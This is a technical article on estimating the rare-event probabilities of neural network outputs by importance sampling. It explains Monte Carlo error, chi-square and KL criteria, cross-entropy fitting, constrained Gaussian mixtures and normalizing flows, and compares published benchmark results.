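# Estimating rare-event probabilities of neural network outputs by importance sampling with a learned proposal

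## Rare outputs, plain Monte Carlo and importance sampling

A neural network's output is random when its weights, its input, or the draws it uses to generate text are random. A rare event here is an output passing a threshold, which happens with some small probability $p$, such as one in a hundred thousand or one in ten million. Plain Monte Carlo estimates $p$ by drawing many outputs and calculating the fraction that pass. Importance sampling draws from a different distribution, called the proposal, under which the event is common, and weights each draw to correct for the change. A learned proposal is one that an algorithm has fitted to the event.

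Wind and waves bend the support structure of an offshore wind turbine, for example, and engineers want to know the bending load because it causes fatigue. Strain gauges measure the load directly, but they usually wear out before the turbine does. In *Farm-wide virtual load monitoring for offshore wind structures via Bayesian neural networks*, Hlaing, Morato and colleagues (2022) trained a network to predict the load from signals that are easier to record, such as wind speed, rotor speed and tower acceleration. If the structure has a safety limit $L$, we may want to estimate the probability that the network predicts a load above $L$.

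For an ordinary network the question would be odd, since such a network returns one number for each set of signals. It consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the outputs of the layer before it by numbers called weights, adds them up together with a constant (the bias, which counts as one more weight), and passes the sum through a fixed function. Training settles on a single value for every weight. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over the weights instead. Before any data come in, this distribution is the prior, commonly a Gaussian with mean zero. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data $D$ to give the posterior,

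$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)},$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. Each draw of $\theta$ is a complete network with its own predicted load $f(x,\theta)$ for the signals $x$, and the question about the turbine becomes a question about how much posterior probability lies on weights with $f(x,\theta) > L$.

Hlaing and colleagues used the spread of the predictions to flag turbines on which the network was unreliable, which takes only a mean and a variance. A probability far out in the tail is much harder to get from the same draws. (Their network also predicts a noise level for each load. The event here concerns the mean load, so that the weights are the only random thing.)

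The size of the network enters as both width and dimension, which are easy to confuse. Width is the number of units in a hidden layer, a layer between input and output. Dimension is the number of random quantities in one draw. Cho, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Structural Health Monitoring with Bayesian Neural Networks*, built a network that turns 12 strain-gauge readings from a carbon-fibre specimen into 8 numbers describing the whole strain field, through three hidden layers of 100 units each. Its width is 100, and its dimension is 22,308, counting one weight per connection and one bias per unit. At a width of 200 the dimension would be 84,608, nearly four times as large, because the number of connections between two hidden layers grows with the square of the width. Papers commonly treat all these weights as one point in a space of $d$ dimensions, as *On theoretical guarantees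 and a blessing of dimensionality for nonconvex sampling* (2024) does.

The weights can also be drawn from the prior, which describes the network before training. The theory is easiest in this case because the weights are usually independent Gaussians, whereas posterior weights depend on one another through the data. The posterior's normalising constant $p(D)$ is also usually intractable, so posterior problems often call for self-normalised importance sampling.

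One can also fix the weights and let the inputs vary. *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2020) feeds Gaussian inputs $X$ to a trained network $g$ and estimates the probability that $g(X) \geq \gamma$. This might represent the chance that a small random disturbance changes a classifier's answer. The dimension is then the length of the input, regardless of the number of weights. With a language model, both the weights and the prompt can stay fixed while the model samples its reply token by token from the probabilities it computes, and the event is some unwanted kind of reply. The two estimators below have the same form in all of these cases, except that "a draw" means something different in each.

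### Counting hits

Write $\pi$ for the target distribution, the one under which the probability is wanted, and $A$ for the event. Plain Monte Carlo takes $N$ independent draws $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$ from $\pi$ and reports the fraction that land in $A$:

$$\hat p_{\mathrm{MC}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}_A(\theta_i).$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}_A$ equals 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so it has mean $p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. Averaging $N$ independent copies divides the variance by $N$. The relative error, which is the standard deviation of the estimate divided by $p$, is therefore

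$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}.$$

The division by $p$ matters because an absolute error of 0.001 is negligible when $p$ is one half but is a thousand times $p$ when $p$ is one in a million. Achieving a relative error of $\varepsilon$ takes $N = (1-p)/(p\varepsilon^2)$ draws, or roughly $1/(p\varepsilon^2)$ when $p$ is small. *Maximizing Reliability with Bayesian Optimization* (Buckingham, Couckuyt and Branke, 2026) gives a figure of about a billion draws for a 10% relative error at $p = 10^{-7}$. Probabilities this small arise in memory chip design. A chip contains millions of cells, so each cell may fail with a probability of at most $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-6}$ if the chip is to be reliable.

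A relative error of 10% means that the estimate's standard deviation is 10% of $p$, so a single estimate can miss by more than that. By the bound that Bai and colleagues use, $2000(1-p)/p$ draws are enough to keep the probability of missing by more than 10% below one in twenty. For $p = 10^{-7}$, that is twenty billion draws. The bound is crude, and a normal approximation gives about four billion, but both counts grow like $1/p$.

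The formula contains neither the dimension nor the width, which is important for large networks. Counting hits among networks with a hundred million random weights takes exactly as many draws as counting hits among coin tosses with the same $p$, although each draw takes more computation. With importance sampling, the number of draws needed can depend on the dimension and width, and this causes much of the method's difficulty with neural networks.

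The count is often zero. The probability of no hits in $N$ independent draws is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives $p \approx -\ln(0.05)/N \approx 3/N$, so if there are no hits, the 95% upper confidence bound on $p$ is about $3/N$. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it for side effects that no patient in a trial has shown. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30 and warns against reading zero events as proof that the effect does not occur.

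By this standard, the number of samples usually drawn from a Bayesian neural network is too small to show that $p$ is very low. The benchmark in *probly* (2026), a work on uncertainty-aware machine learning, uses 100 weight samples per prediction, and zero hits among 100 would leave $p$ anywhere up to 3%. Cho and colleagues collected 1,000 posterior samples. If none of them put a strain above some limit, the bound would be 0.3%. Even that is optimistic, because they used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves through the weight space step by step. Its successive draws resemble each other and so carry less information than independent ones. Both sample sizes are reasonable for estimating a mean and a spread, which takes far fewer draws than estimating a tail probability. But a claim that $p$ is below one in a million would need three million independent draws without a hit.

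The rule bounds the event's probability only under the distribution that the draws come from, and taking more draws does not remove this limit. Like most users of large Bayesian networks, Hlaing and colleagues replaced the exact posterior with a simpler fitted distribution. Two distributions that agree closely in the middle can differ by orders of magnitude in the tail.

### Sampling from a proposal

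Importance sampling starts from a small rearrangement. Let $q$ be the density of the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by it inside the integral for $p$ gives

$$p = \int \mathbf{1}_A(\theta)\,\pi(\theta)\,d\theta = \int \mathbf{1}_A(\theta)\,\frac{\pi(\theta)}{q(\theta)}\,q(\theta)\,d\theta,$$

and the right-hand side is an average over draws from $q$. The estimator follows directly:

$$\hat p_{\mathrm{IS}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}_A(\theta_i)\,\frac{\pi(\theta_i)}{q(\theta_i)}, \qquad \theta_i \sim q.$$

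The ratio $\pi/q$ is the importance weight. If the proposal $q$ samples a region a thousand times as often as $\pi$ does, each hit there has weight 1/1000. Each term has expectation $p$, so the average is an unbiased estimator of $p$ for any $N$.

The rearrangement requires $q$ to be positive wherever $\pi$ is positive inside the event $A$. If the proposal puts no density on some part of $A$, no draw lands there, and the expected value of the estimate falls short of $p$ by the probability of that part under $\pi$, however many draws are taken. The proposal can be zero outside $A$ because draws there contribute nothing to the estimate.

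How accurate the estimate is depends on how closely $q$ resembles one particular distribution, namely the target restricted to the event and rescaled to total probability one,

$$\pi_A(\theta) = \frac{\mathbf{1}_A(\theta)\,\pi(\theta)}{p}.$$

To see this, write $W$ for a single term of the sum. Its second moment is $\int_A \pi^2/q$, and since $\pi = p\,\pi_A$ inside the event, this equals $p^2 \int \pi_A^2/q$. Subtracting the squared mean $p^2$ leaves the variance, and dividing by $p^2 N$ gives the relative mean-squared error of the average:

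$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\hat p_{\mathrm{IS}}}{p} - 1\right)^2\right] = \frac{1}{N}\left(\int \frac{\pi_A(\theta)^2}{q(\theta)}\,d\theta - 1\right) = \frac{\chi^2(\pi_A \,\|\, q)}{N}.$$

The bracket is the chi-square divergence from $\pi_A$ to $q$. It is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows quickly where $q$ is much smaller than $\pi_A$. Wang, Katsevich and Tong (2026) build their analysis in *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* on this identity, which is exact for every $N$. Plain Monte Carlo is the special case $q = \pi$. The integral is then $1/p$ and the divergence is $(1-p)/p$, which gives the earlier formula.

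Setting $q = \pi_A$ makes the error vanish. Every draw then lands in the event with the same weight, $\pi/\pi_A = p$, so a single draw would return the exact answer. $\pi_A$ is therefore called the zero-variance proposal. But computing the weight requires the density of $\pi_A$, which contains the unknown $p$. In practice, one looks for a distribution that is easy to sample, has a computable density, and is close to $\pi_A$. The methods for fitting such a distribution differ mostly in how they measure closeness.

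### The tail of a normal distribution

As a simple example, let $Z$ be a standard normal variable. The event $Z > 4$ has probability $p \approx 3.17 \times 10^{-5}$. For 10% relative error, plain Monte Carlo needs $(1-p)/(0.01\,p)$ draws, or about 3.2 million.

Now take as proposal a normal with mean 4 and variance 1. About half its draws land in the event. The weight of a draw at $z$ is the ratio of the two densities, which simplifies to $e^{8-4z}$, so a draw right at the threshold gets a weight of about $3.4 \times 10^{-4}$ and a draw at 5 gets about $6 \times 10^{-6}$. Completing the square in the second moment gives

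$$\int_4^\infty \frac{\phi(z)^2}{\phi(z-4)}\,dz = e^{16}\,P(Z > 8) \approx 5.53 \times 10^{-9},$$

where $\phi$ is the standard normal density. Dividing by $p^2$ and subtracting one leaves a chi-square divergence of about 4.5. For 10% relative error that means about 450 draws, a saving by a factor of 7,000.

The number of draws saved depends heavily on the shape of the event. Suppose the event were $|Z| > 4$, which adds a second piece on the negative side and doubles the probability. The table gives the number of draws needed for 10% relative error under each of four proposals, calculated with the same formula.

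| Proposal | Draws for $Z > 4$ | Draws for $\lvert Z\rvert > 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, variance 1 (plain Monte Carlo) | 3.2 million | 1.6 million |
| Mean 4, variance 1 | 450 | about $10^{17}$ |
| Mean 0, variance 16 | 3,600 | 1,750 |
| Mean 4.23, variance 0.047 | infinite variance | infinite variance |

The proposal with mean 4 satisfies the support condition for the two-sided event, since a normal density is positive everywhere. But a draw falls at or below $-4$ with a probability of only about $6 \times 10^{-16}$, so no realistic run would contain one, and any such draw would carry a weight of $e^{24}$ or more. The resulting estimate would be about $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$, half the true value, while the error estimated from the scatter of the weights would be 10%.

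Practitioners usually judge a run by that scatter. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, describe how a poor proposal can produce many hits with moderate weights, and so a reassuring sample variance, before it has drawn any sample from the most probable region of the event. They show that, for sums of many independent terms, a run with too few draws tends either to record no hits or to settle on the probability of some smaller event inside $A$. The two-sided example has the same defect in a simpler setting. L’Ecuyer, Blanchet and colleagues, in *Asymptotic Robustness of Estimators in Rare-Event Simulation*, note that the variance of a rare-event estimator is often harder to estimate than its mean, because estimating it reliably requires control over still higher moments of the weights.

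Buckingham and colleagues mention widening the target, as in the third row, for its simplicity. This proposal wastes most of its draws and needs eight times as many as the shifted normal on the one-sided event, but it covers both sides, which looks like a good trade-off in one dimension.

The proposal in the last row is the normal distribution with the same mean and variance as the zero-variance proposal, which is the distribution of $Z$ given that $Z > 4$. Its variance is below one half, which is too small for a normal target with variance 1. Far out in the tail, the proposal's density falls faster than the square of the target's, so the integral of $\pi^2/q$ diverges. Lorek, Nowak and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures*, illustrate this danger with $|Z| > 4$ and quote the statistician Art Owen, who called importance sampling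 "the hardest variance reduction method to use well".

The narrow proposal is still useful on the one-sided event. More than 99% of the event's probability lies between 4 and 5, and over that range no weight exceeds about sixteen times $p$. A run of a few hundred draws would usually come out close to the truth, with a slight tendency to fall below it. Variance is the wrong guide here, and a better one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence $K$ from $\pi_A$ to $q$, which is the average of $\ln(\pi_A/q)$ over draws from $\pi_A$. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the estimate starts to be reliable at roughly $e^{K}$ draws. The value of $e^K$ is exactly $1/p$ for plain Monte Carlo, 4.3 for the normal with mean 4 and variance 1, and 1.5 for the narrow normal.

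*Context-aware surrogate modeling for balancing approximation and sampling costs* (2020) states the inequality $e^K \leq 1 + \chi^2$, so a small chi-square divergence guarantees a small $K$, but not the converse. A finite variance is not enough to make an estimate trustworthy, as the two-sided example with the shifted normal shows, nor is it strictly necessary. It is still sensible to require one when nobody knows where the event lies, because unbounded weights are then a real possibility.

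### The cost of finding the proposal

In the example the proposal came for free, because anyone can see that the event starts at 4. For a network with thousands of random weights, finding a proposal takes many evaluations of the network, and the comparison has to include them. Let $C_{\mathrm{fit}}$ be the cost of finding the proposal, $c_{\mathrm{IS}}$ the cost of one weighted draw and $c_{\mathrm{MC}}$ the cost of one plain draw. For the same relative error $\varepsilon$, importance sampling is cheaper when

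$$C_{\mathrm{fit}} < \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(c_{\mathrm{MC}}\,\frac{1-p}{p} - c_{\mathrm{IS}}\,\chi^2(\pi_A \,\|\, q)\right).$$

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) expresses the same comparison as a ratio. It spreads the training compute over the weighted draws, adds each draw's share to the compute for that draw, and divides the total compute for plain Monte Carlo by the total for importance sampling at equal accuracy. Importance sampling needs less compute when the ratio is above one.

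If the two kinds of draw take the same compute and the fitted proposal is good, the second term in the bracket is negligible, and the break-even probability is about $c_{\mathrm{MC}}/(\varepsilon^2 C_{\mathrm{fit}})$. A proposal that took a million network evaluations to fit saves compute overall at 10% relative error once $p$ is below about $10^{-4}$. At 50% relative error, the threshold drops to about $4 \times 10^{-6}$. At $p = 0.01$, plain Monte Carlo reaches 10% relative error in 9,900 draws, and almost any fitting procedure for a large network would take more compute than that.

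For Bayesian networks, the assumption that plain and weighted draws take equal computation can be badly wrong. Scoring an existing posterior sample takes one pass through the network. Weighting a draw from a proposal requires the posterior density at that draw, and computing this density exactly requires the network's prediction on every training example. With tens of thousands of training examples, one weighted draw can take as much computation as tens of thousands of plain ones. The gap closes if the posterior samples don't exist yet, since producing them also requires repeated passes over the data, or if the posterior is approximated by a Gaussian, whose density is simple to compute.

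Plain draws have another advantage, which the formula for a single event leaves out. The same set of sampled networks can be used to estimate the probability for every input $x$ and every limit $L$. A proposal fitted to one limit at one input may be nearly useless for the next, so $C_{\mathrm{fit}}$ recurs with each new event unless the proposal carries over. For a user with a thousand inputs to check, the relevant comparison is therefore between a thousand fits and one long plain run.

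Theorists prefer to ask what happens as the event becomes rarer. Two criteria, which L’Ecuyer and colleagues define formally, serve for this.

- Logarithmic efficiency: $\ln \mathbb{E}_q[W^2]/\ln p \to 2$ as $p \to 0$, so that $\chi^2(\pi_A \,\|\, q)$ grows more slowly than any positive power of $1/p$.
- Bounded relative error: $\chi^2(\pi_A \,\|\, q)$ stays below one fixed constant however small $p$ becomes.

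A normal proposal shifted to the threshold is logarithmically efficient but does not have bounded relative error, though for most purposes the difference matters little. For the event $Z > t$ with a proposal of mean $t$ and variance 1, the divergence grows without bound, roughly like $1.25\,t$, but much more slowly than $1/p$. At $t = 8$, where $p$ is about $6 \times 10^{-16}$, reaching 10% relative error takes about 930 draws, compared with $1.6 \times 10^{17}$ for plain Monte Carlo.

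Both criteria assume a fixed proposal for each value of $p$. A learned proposal depends on the random samples used to fit it, so rerunning the algorithm gives a different $q$ and a different $\chi^2$. An unlucky fit can miss part of the event even when the average fit is excellent. Tuffin and Ridder (2012), in *Probabilistic Bounded Relative Error for Rare Event Simulation Learning Techniques*, point out that the standard definitions do not fit learned proposals.

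## Learning a proposal: the cross-entropy method, mixtures and flows

Many algorithms for fitting a proposal to a rare event build on the cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein formalised in 1999. Lorek and colleagues use it as a baseline and as the starting point for their own method, and their comparison is this section's main example.

### The cross-entropy method

Let $s(\theta)$ be the network's output for a draw $\theta$, so the event $A$ is $s(\theta) > L$. The user picks a family of distributions $q_v$, such as the normal distributions, and the algorithm fits the parameters $v$. It starts with $q_0 = \pi$ and runs as follows.

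1. Draw $M$ points from the current proposal $q_{t-1}$ and compute their outputs.
2. Set a temporary threshold $\ell_t$ that only the top fraction of the outputs exceeds, say the top tenth. If $\ell_t$ comes out above $L$, use $L$.
3. Weight each point above $\ell_t$ by $\pi/q_{t-1}$, and fit $q_t$ to these points by weighted maximum likelihood.
4. Return to step 1 until the threshold has reached $L$.
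5. Draw a fresh sample from the last proposal and compute $\hat p_{\mathrm{IS}}$.

The fit in step 3 minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the zero-variance proposal to $q_v$, which splits into two terms:

$$\int \pi_A \ln \frac{\pi_A}{q_v} = \int \pi_A \ln \pi_A - \int \pi_A \ln q_v.$$

Only the last term depends on $v$. Since $\pi_A$ is $\pi$ on the event divided by $p$, the best $v$ maximises $\int_A \pi \ln q_v$, and the unknown $p$ has dropped out. Weighted draws from the previous proposal estimate this integral by

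$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}_A(\theta_i)\,\frac{\pi(\theta_i)}{q_{t-1}(\theta_i)}\,\ln q_v(\theta_i),$$

which is a weighted log-likelihood. Early rounds use the easier event $s(\theta) > \ell_t$ in place of $A$.

Suppose again that the event is $Z > 4$. The proposals are normal with variance 1, so only the mean needs fitting, and each round uses enough draws to make sampling noise negligible. In round one the draws come from the standard normal, so all weights equal 1, and a tenth of the draws exceed 1.28. The mean of these kept draws, 1.76, becomes the mean of the next proposal. In round two a tenth of the draws exceed 3.04. A draw at 4 now has less than a fifth of the weight of a draw at 3.04, so the weighted mean of the kept draws is 3.32, whereas the unweighted mean would be 3.51.

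A quarter of the draws from the new proposal exceed 4, so the next threshold is 4 and the last fit has mean 4.23. The final estimate needs about 450 draws for 10% relative error, the same as with the hand-picked mean of 4. With 1,000 draws per round, the whole computation takes about 3,450 evaluations, compared with 3.2 million for plain Monte Carlo.

If we also fit the variance, the last fit is the narrow normal from the earlier table, whose estimator has infinite variance. As the event gets rarer, its probability concentrates near the boundary, so the fitted normal narrows too. Lorek and colleagues call this covariance collapse.

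### Forward and reverse divergence

The cross-entropy method minimises the forward divergence, from $\pi_A$ to $q$. Variational methods minimise the reverse divergence, which averages $\ln(q/\pi_A)$ over draws from $q$. Suppose $q$ is proportional to $\pi_A$ on a part of the event that holds a share $r$ of its probability, and is zero on the rest. The forward divergence is then infinite, while the reverse divergence is $-\ln r$, which is 0.69 if half the event is missing and 0.01 if one percent is missing. Minimising the reverse divergence therefore does little to push $q$ into regions that it does not already cover.

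For example, the forward fit of a single normal to $|Z| > 4$ has mean 0 and variance 17.9. It covers both sides, and about a third of its draws are hits. A reverse fit concentrates on one side, because a normal wide enough for both would place many draws in the gap between them.

Forward fitting gives less protection in practice than in theory because the algorithm has to average over weighted draws from an earlier proposal instead of over $\pi_A$ itself, and a region without draws adds nothing to the sum. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe an extreme case in *Rare Event Probability Learning by Normalizing Flows*. If the proposal is concentrated where the target density is almost zero, every weight is tiny and the sampled forward loss is close to zero, although the true divergence is enormous. They could not train their proposals properly with this loss, so they used the reverse divergence.

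Reverse fitting has its own difficulty because $\ln \pi_A$ is minus infinity outside the event. The usual remedy is to replace the indicator with a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 around the threshold. Lorek and colleagues found that reverse fits worked well only for a fairly narrow range of curve widths, and they set the width automatically from the spread of the outputs.

### Starting without hits

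Fitting a proposal directly at the threshold $L$ requires some initial draws that hit the rare event. Lorek and colleagues use 25,000 draws per round, and their rarest event has a probability of $4.8 \times 10^{-6}$, so the expected number of hits in a first round is 0.12, and there would usually be nothing to fit. One way to address this cold-start problem is to raise the threshold in stages, as the cross-entropy method does. But the importance weights can vary so much between draws, especially in many dimensions, that a handful of points determines each new fit.

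The paper's own method separates coverage from fitting. The coverage stage raises the threshold as before but ignores the weights, because its proposal only needs to produce plenty of hits. The method then does one careful fit at the true threshold, forward or reverse, using weighted draws from the coverage proposal. This is also faster than cross-entropy with a full fit at every threshold. On a 100-dimensional problem, the method took about 234 seconds with a forward fit, including about 8 seconds for the coverage stage, while cross-entropy took about 1,570 seconds.

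Without the weights, the proposal's variance can collapse before the search reaches the rare event. In the normal example with $Z > 4$, suppose both the mean and the variance are fitted to the unweighted top tenth. The variance then shrinks by a factor of about six in every round, so the steps get shorter, the mean converges to 2.98 and the threshold never reaches 4. If the variance cannot fall below one half, the threshold passes 4 in the fourth round. A similar collapse may explain why the coverage stage without a lower limit on the variance returned zero in all twenty runs on four of the seven test problems. A fixed limit can also slow the search, so the algorithm relaxes it when the thresholds stop rising and restores it at the end.

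### Keeping the variance finite

The lower limit of one half comes from a short calculation. Let the target be normal with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and let the proposal be a mixture $q = \sum_k \alpha_k q_k$ of normals with means $\mu_k$ and covariances $\Sigma_k$. The estimator has finite variance if $\int_A \pi^2/q$ is finite. Because $q \geq \alpha_k q_k$ for any component, this integral is at most $1/\alpha_k$ times $\int \pi^2/q_k$ over the whole space, where

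$$\frac{\pi(\theta)^2}{q_k(\theta)} \propto \exp\left(-(\theta-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(\theta-\mu) + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma_k^{-1}(\theta-\mu_k)\right).$$

Far from the centre the quadratic terms dominate, and they add up to $-\theta^\top(\Sigma^{-1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_k^{-1})\theta$. The integral converges if the matrix in the bracket is positive definite, which is equivalent to

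$$\Sigma_k \succ \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma.$$

In words, the component's variance must exceed half the target's variance in every direction. This condition was already known for a single normal. Lorek and colleagues extended it to mixtures and built it into the fit by writing each covariance as $\tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma$ plus a matrix that the algorithm chooses.

By the bound, one sufficiently wide component is enough, but the condition applies to every component so that it is easy to check without knowing the shape of the event. It is also stricter than necessary for some events. If $A$ is bounded, so are the weights on it, and any normal proposal gives an estimator with finite variance.

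The second moment of the weights can be finite and still very large. Suppose the event depends on only one direction, and the proposal has variance 0.6 instead of 1 in each of 99 other directions. This satisfies the condition, but each of the 99 directions multiplies the second moment by $0.6/\sqrt{0.2} \approx 1.34$, and together they multiply it by about $4 \times 10^{12}$.

### Seven test problems

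Lorek and colleagues tested their method on seven events under Gaussian distributions, using proposals with 16 components. They made 20 final estimates per method, each from 100,000 draws. Fitting used another 25,000 draws per round. The baselines include subset simulation, which uses a Markov chain to estimate each conditional probability in a series of nested events, then multiplies the estimates. The table gives the relative errors in percent. The plain Monte Carlo column is calculated from the formula for its relative error. The cross-entropy and reverse-divergence baselines also satisfy the covariance condition.

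| Event (dimension) | $p$ | Plain Monte Carlo | Subset simulation | Cross-entropy | Reverse divergence | Coverage, then forward | Coverage, then reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two discs (2) | $4.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 144 | 145 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Four branches (2) | $2.2 \times 10^{-3}$ | 6.7 | 8.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| One curved boundary (2) | $4.2 \times 10^{-3}$ | 4.9 | 5.4 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
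| Sum of lognormals (10) | $4.7 \times 10^{-4}$ | 15 | 12 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Powell function (40) | $3.2 \times 10^{-5}$ | 56 | 59 | 3.3 | 3.2 | 18 | 4.3 |
| ResNet-18, linearised (62) | $6.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | 41 | 49 | 60 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| Linear function (100) | $2.3 \times 10^{-4}$ | 21 | 39 | 64 | 0.6 | 19 | 0.6 |

In up to ten dimensions, every fitted proposal does well, and the choice of method hardly matters. In higher dimensions, forward fits become erratic while reverse fits stay accurate. A sequential Monte Carlo baseline, which moves a population of draws through rising thresholds, mostly did worse than subset simulation.

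Subset simulation looks surprisingly bad in the table, where it is no better than plain Monte Carlo on most of the problems. But Helal and Elvira (2026), in *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling*, used it to estimate a probability of $3.4 \times 10^{-7}$ in 100 dimensions with an error of 23%, using 50,000 draws per level. That event is much rarer than any in the table, so the table probably understates what subset simulation can do.

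The ResNet row comes closest to a network with random weights. ResNet-18 is an image classifier with millions of weights in 62 groups. Lorek and colleagues multiply each group by its own factor $1 + 0.2x_i$, with $x_i$ standard normal, and estimate the probability that the loss on 24 images rises by more than 5.16. To save computation, they replace the loss with its first-order approximation, which is linear in the $x_i$ and therefore Gaussian, so the probability could be looked up in a normal table. The event in the last row is also linear. Both events are everything on one side of a flat boundary, so a reverse fit has no separate region to miss. The good results of reverse fitting in high dimension are therefore little evidence of how it performs on events with several parts.

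For the 100-dimensional linear function, the 20 cross-entropy estimates ranged from $2.0 \times 10^{-9}$ to $7.8 \times 10^{-4}$, and their average was $3.9 \times 10^{-5}$, a sixth of the true value. One twentieth of the largest estimate is also $3.9 \times 10^{-5}$, so a single run accounts for nearly the whole average, and each of the other nineteen must have been below about 1.5% of the true value. The spread across runs was above 400%, so the reported 64% presumably reflects the scatter of the weights within single runs. Lorek and colleagues count a run as a failure only if it returns zero or a non-finite number, and by that count this method never failed. All 20 runs also used the same fitted proposal, so the spread across them excludes the variation between fits.

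The covariance condition makes estimates less accurate where it is not needed. On the Powell function, a cross-entropy fit with six components had a relative error of 0.9% without the condition and 3.3% with it, so the constrained fit would need about fourteen times as many draws to reach the same error. But the unconstrained method estimated the probability as zero on both the linear function and the linearised ResNet. Imposing the condition therefore seems reasonable when nothing is known about the event.

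The size of the covariance matrices is a more basic obstacle for Bayesian networks. The strain-field network of Cho and colleagues has 22,308 weights, so one full covariance matrix would contain about 249 million distinct numbers, and a mixture of 16 components would need about four billion. Lorek and colleagues suggest low-rank or otherwise structured covariances as an extension.

### Normalizing flows

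A mixture of normals needs many components to follow a curved region. A normalizing flow instead starts from a simple distribution $q_0$ and bends it with a trainable, invertible function $T$. Each sample is $\theta = T(z)$ with $z$ drawn from $q_0$, and its density is

$$q(\theta) = q_0(z)\,\left|\det \frac{\partial T}{\partial z}\right|^{-1}.$$

The function $T$ is itself a neural network, built from layers whose determinants are cheap to compute.

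Gao and colleagues introduced NOFIS in 2023. It uses a series of nested events, each about ten times rarer than the one before. For each event, it adds eight layers to the flow and trains them with the reverse divergence, keeping the earlier layers fixed. Those earlier layers already place most draws inside the previous event, so many fall inside the next one when training begins, which avoids the cold start.

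Error here is the difference between the base-10 logarithms of the estimate and the true probability. On the two-disc event, NOFIS reached an average error of 0.11, or a factor of about 1.3, with 32,000 evaluations. Cross-entropy with a Gaussian mixture had an error of 0.25 with 35,000 evaluations. On the 40-dimensional Powell function, NOFIS was off by a factor of about 2.4 after 7,000 evaluations, whereas the Gaussian mixture estimated the probability as practically zero.

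Gao and colleagues also ran the ResNet-18 problem with the actual network instead of a linear approximation. NOFIS was off by a factor of about 4 with 18,000 evaluations, slightly worse than subset simulation, which was off by about 3.5 with 20,000. The NOFIS result is not impressive, since a plain Monte Carlo run of 18,000 draws with a single hit would return $5.6 \times 10^{-5}$, almost exactly right, although a third of runs of that size would contain no hits. They repeated the experiment only four times, so the ranking of the two methods is uncertain.

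Helal and Elvira combine the flow with a mixture. Several normal distributions pass through one shared flow, and the training objective favors keeping the components apart, which is meant to stop them all from settling on the same region. The objective also mixes the two divergences. They start with equal weight so that the forward divergence can find new regions, and later the reverse divergence gets 90% of the weight to refine the fit. During training, some of the draws come from a very broad Cauchy distribution. A typical run uses 700 steps of 100 evaluations and then 2,000 final draws.

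On the two-disc event, the reported errors and number of final draws imply a chi-square divergence of about 5 for the fitted constrained mixture of Lorek and colleagues, about 1.5 after they refine it with a flow, and about 0.4 for Helal and Elvira's two-component flow mixture. Flows clearly fit this event better, but the guarantee of finite variance does not apply to them, and Lorek and colleagues treat the flow as an optional last step.

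Helal and Elvira report a spread between runs of 6% in 100 dimensions and 13% in 300, for a nonlinear event with a probability of about $3.5 \times 10^{-7}$. They also tested a strongly non-Gaussian target in which one variable sets the spread of all the others. In 101 dimensions, the average estimate was $6.74 \times 10^{-6}$, against a reference value of $6.85 \times 10^{-6}$. This is encouraging for Bayesian posteriors, which are also rarely Gaussian, but the network of Cho and colleagues has over seventy times as many dimensions as the largest of these tests.

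### When the proposal misses a region

In one of Helal and Elvira's tests, the number of mixture components mattered more than the number of evaluations per training step. The event is $|x_1 x_2| \geq 10$ for two standard normal variables, which has four separate and equally likely regions. With two components and 100 evaluations per step, the relative error was 49%. Increasing the evaluations to 1,000 per step only reduced the error to 38%, while using four components with the original 100 reduced it to 2%. We would expect an error near 50% if most runs covered only two of the four regions.

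A user who does not know the true probability has no such warning. *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations* (Gao and Karniadakis, 2025) illustrates this with a smoothed form of the cross-entropy method. It replaces the hard cut at the threshold with a gradual one that sharpens from round to round, so that every draw contributes to each fit. The test event has three regions in two dimensions, and a parameter $z$ controls how rare it is. The results below are for a proposal with three components, with 50 independent runs per setting.

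| $z$ | Error of the average estimate | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2% | 61% |
| 3.5 | 15% | 32% |
| 4.0 | 23% | 18% |
| 4.5 | 24% | 7% |

As $z$ increased, the estimates became less accurate but agreed more closely across runs. At $z = 3$, some runs presumably found the third region and others did not, so the estimates scattered. At $z = 4.5$, nearly all the runs missed it, and their estimates clustered around the probability of the other two regions. Someone who compared five runs at this setting would probably trust the result. Using six components did not help and gave an error of 31%.

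Gao and Karniadakis propose a safe version with two changes. The algorithm starts with 20 components and prunes those it does not need. It also mixes the proposal with a heavy-tailed distribution, which supplies all the draws in the first round and gradually drops to none as the cut sharpens. At $z = 4.5$ the error fell to 8%, with a spread of 15%. On a two-sided event in two dimensions with probability $8 \times 10^{-11}$, the safe version's average estimate was almost exactly right, with a spread of 5.5%, after about four rounds of 1,000 draws. The smoothed method without the changes was 23% off.

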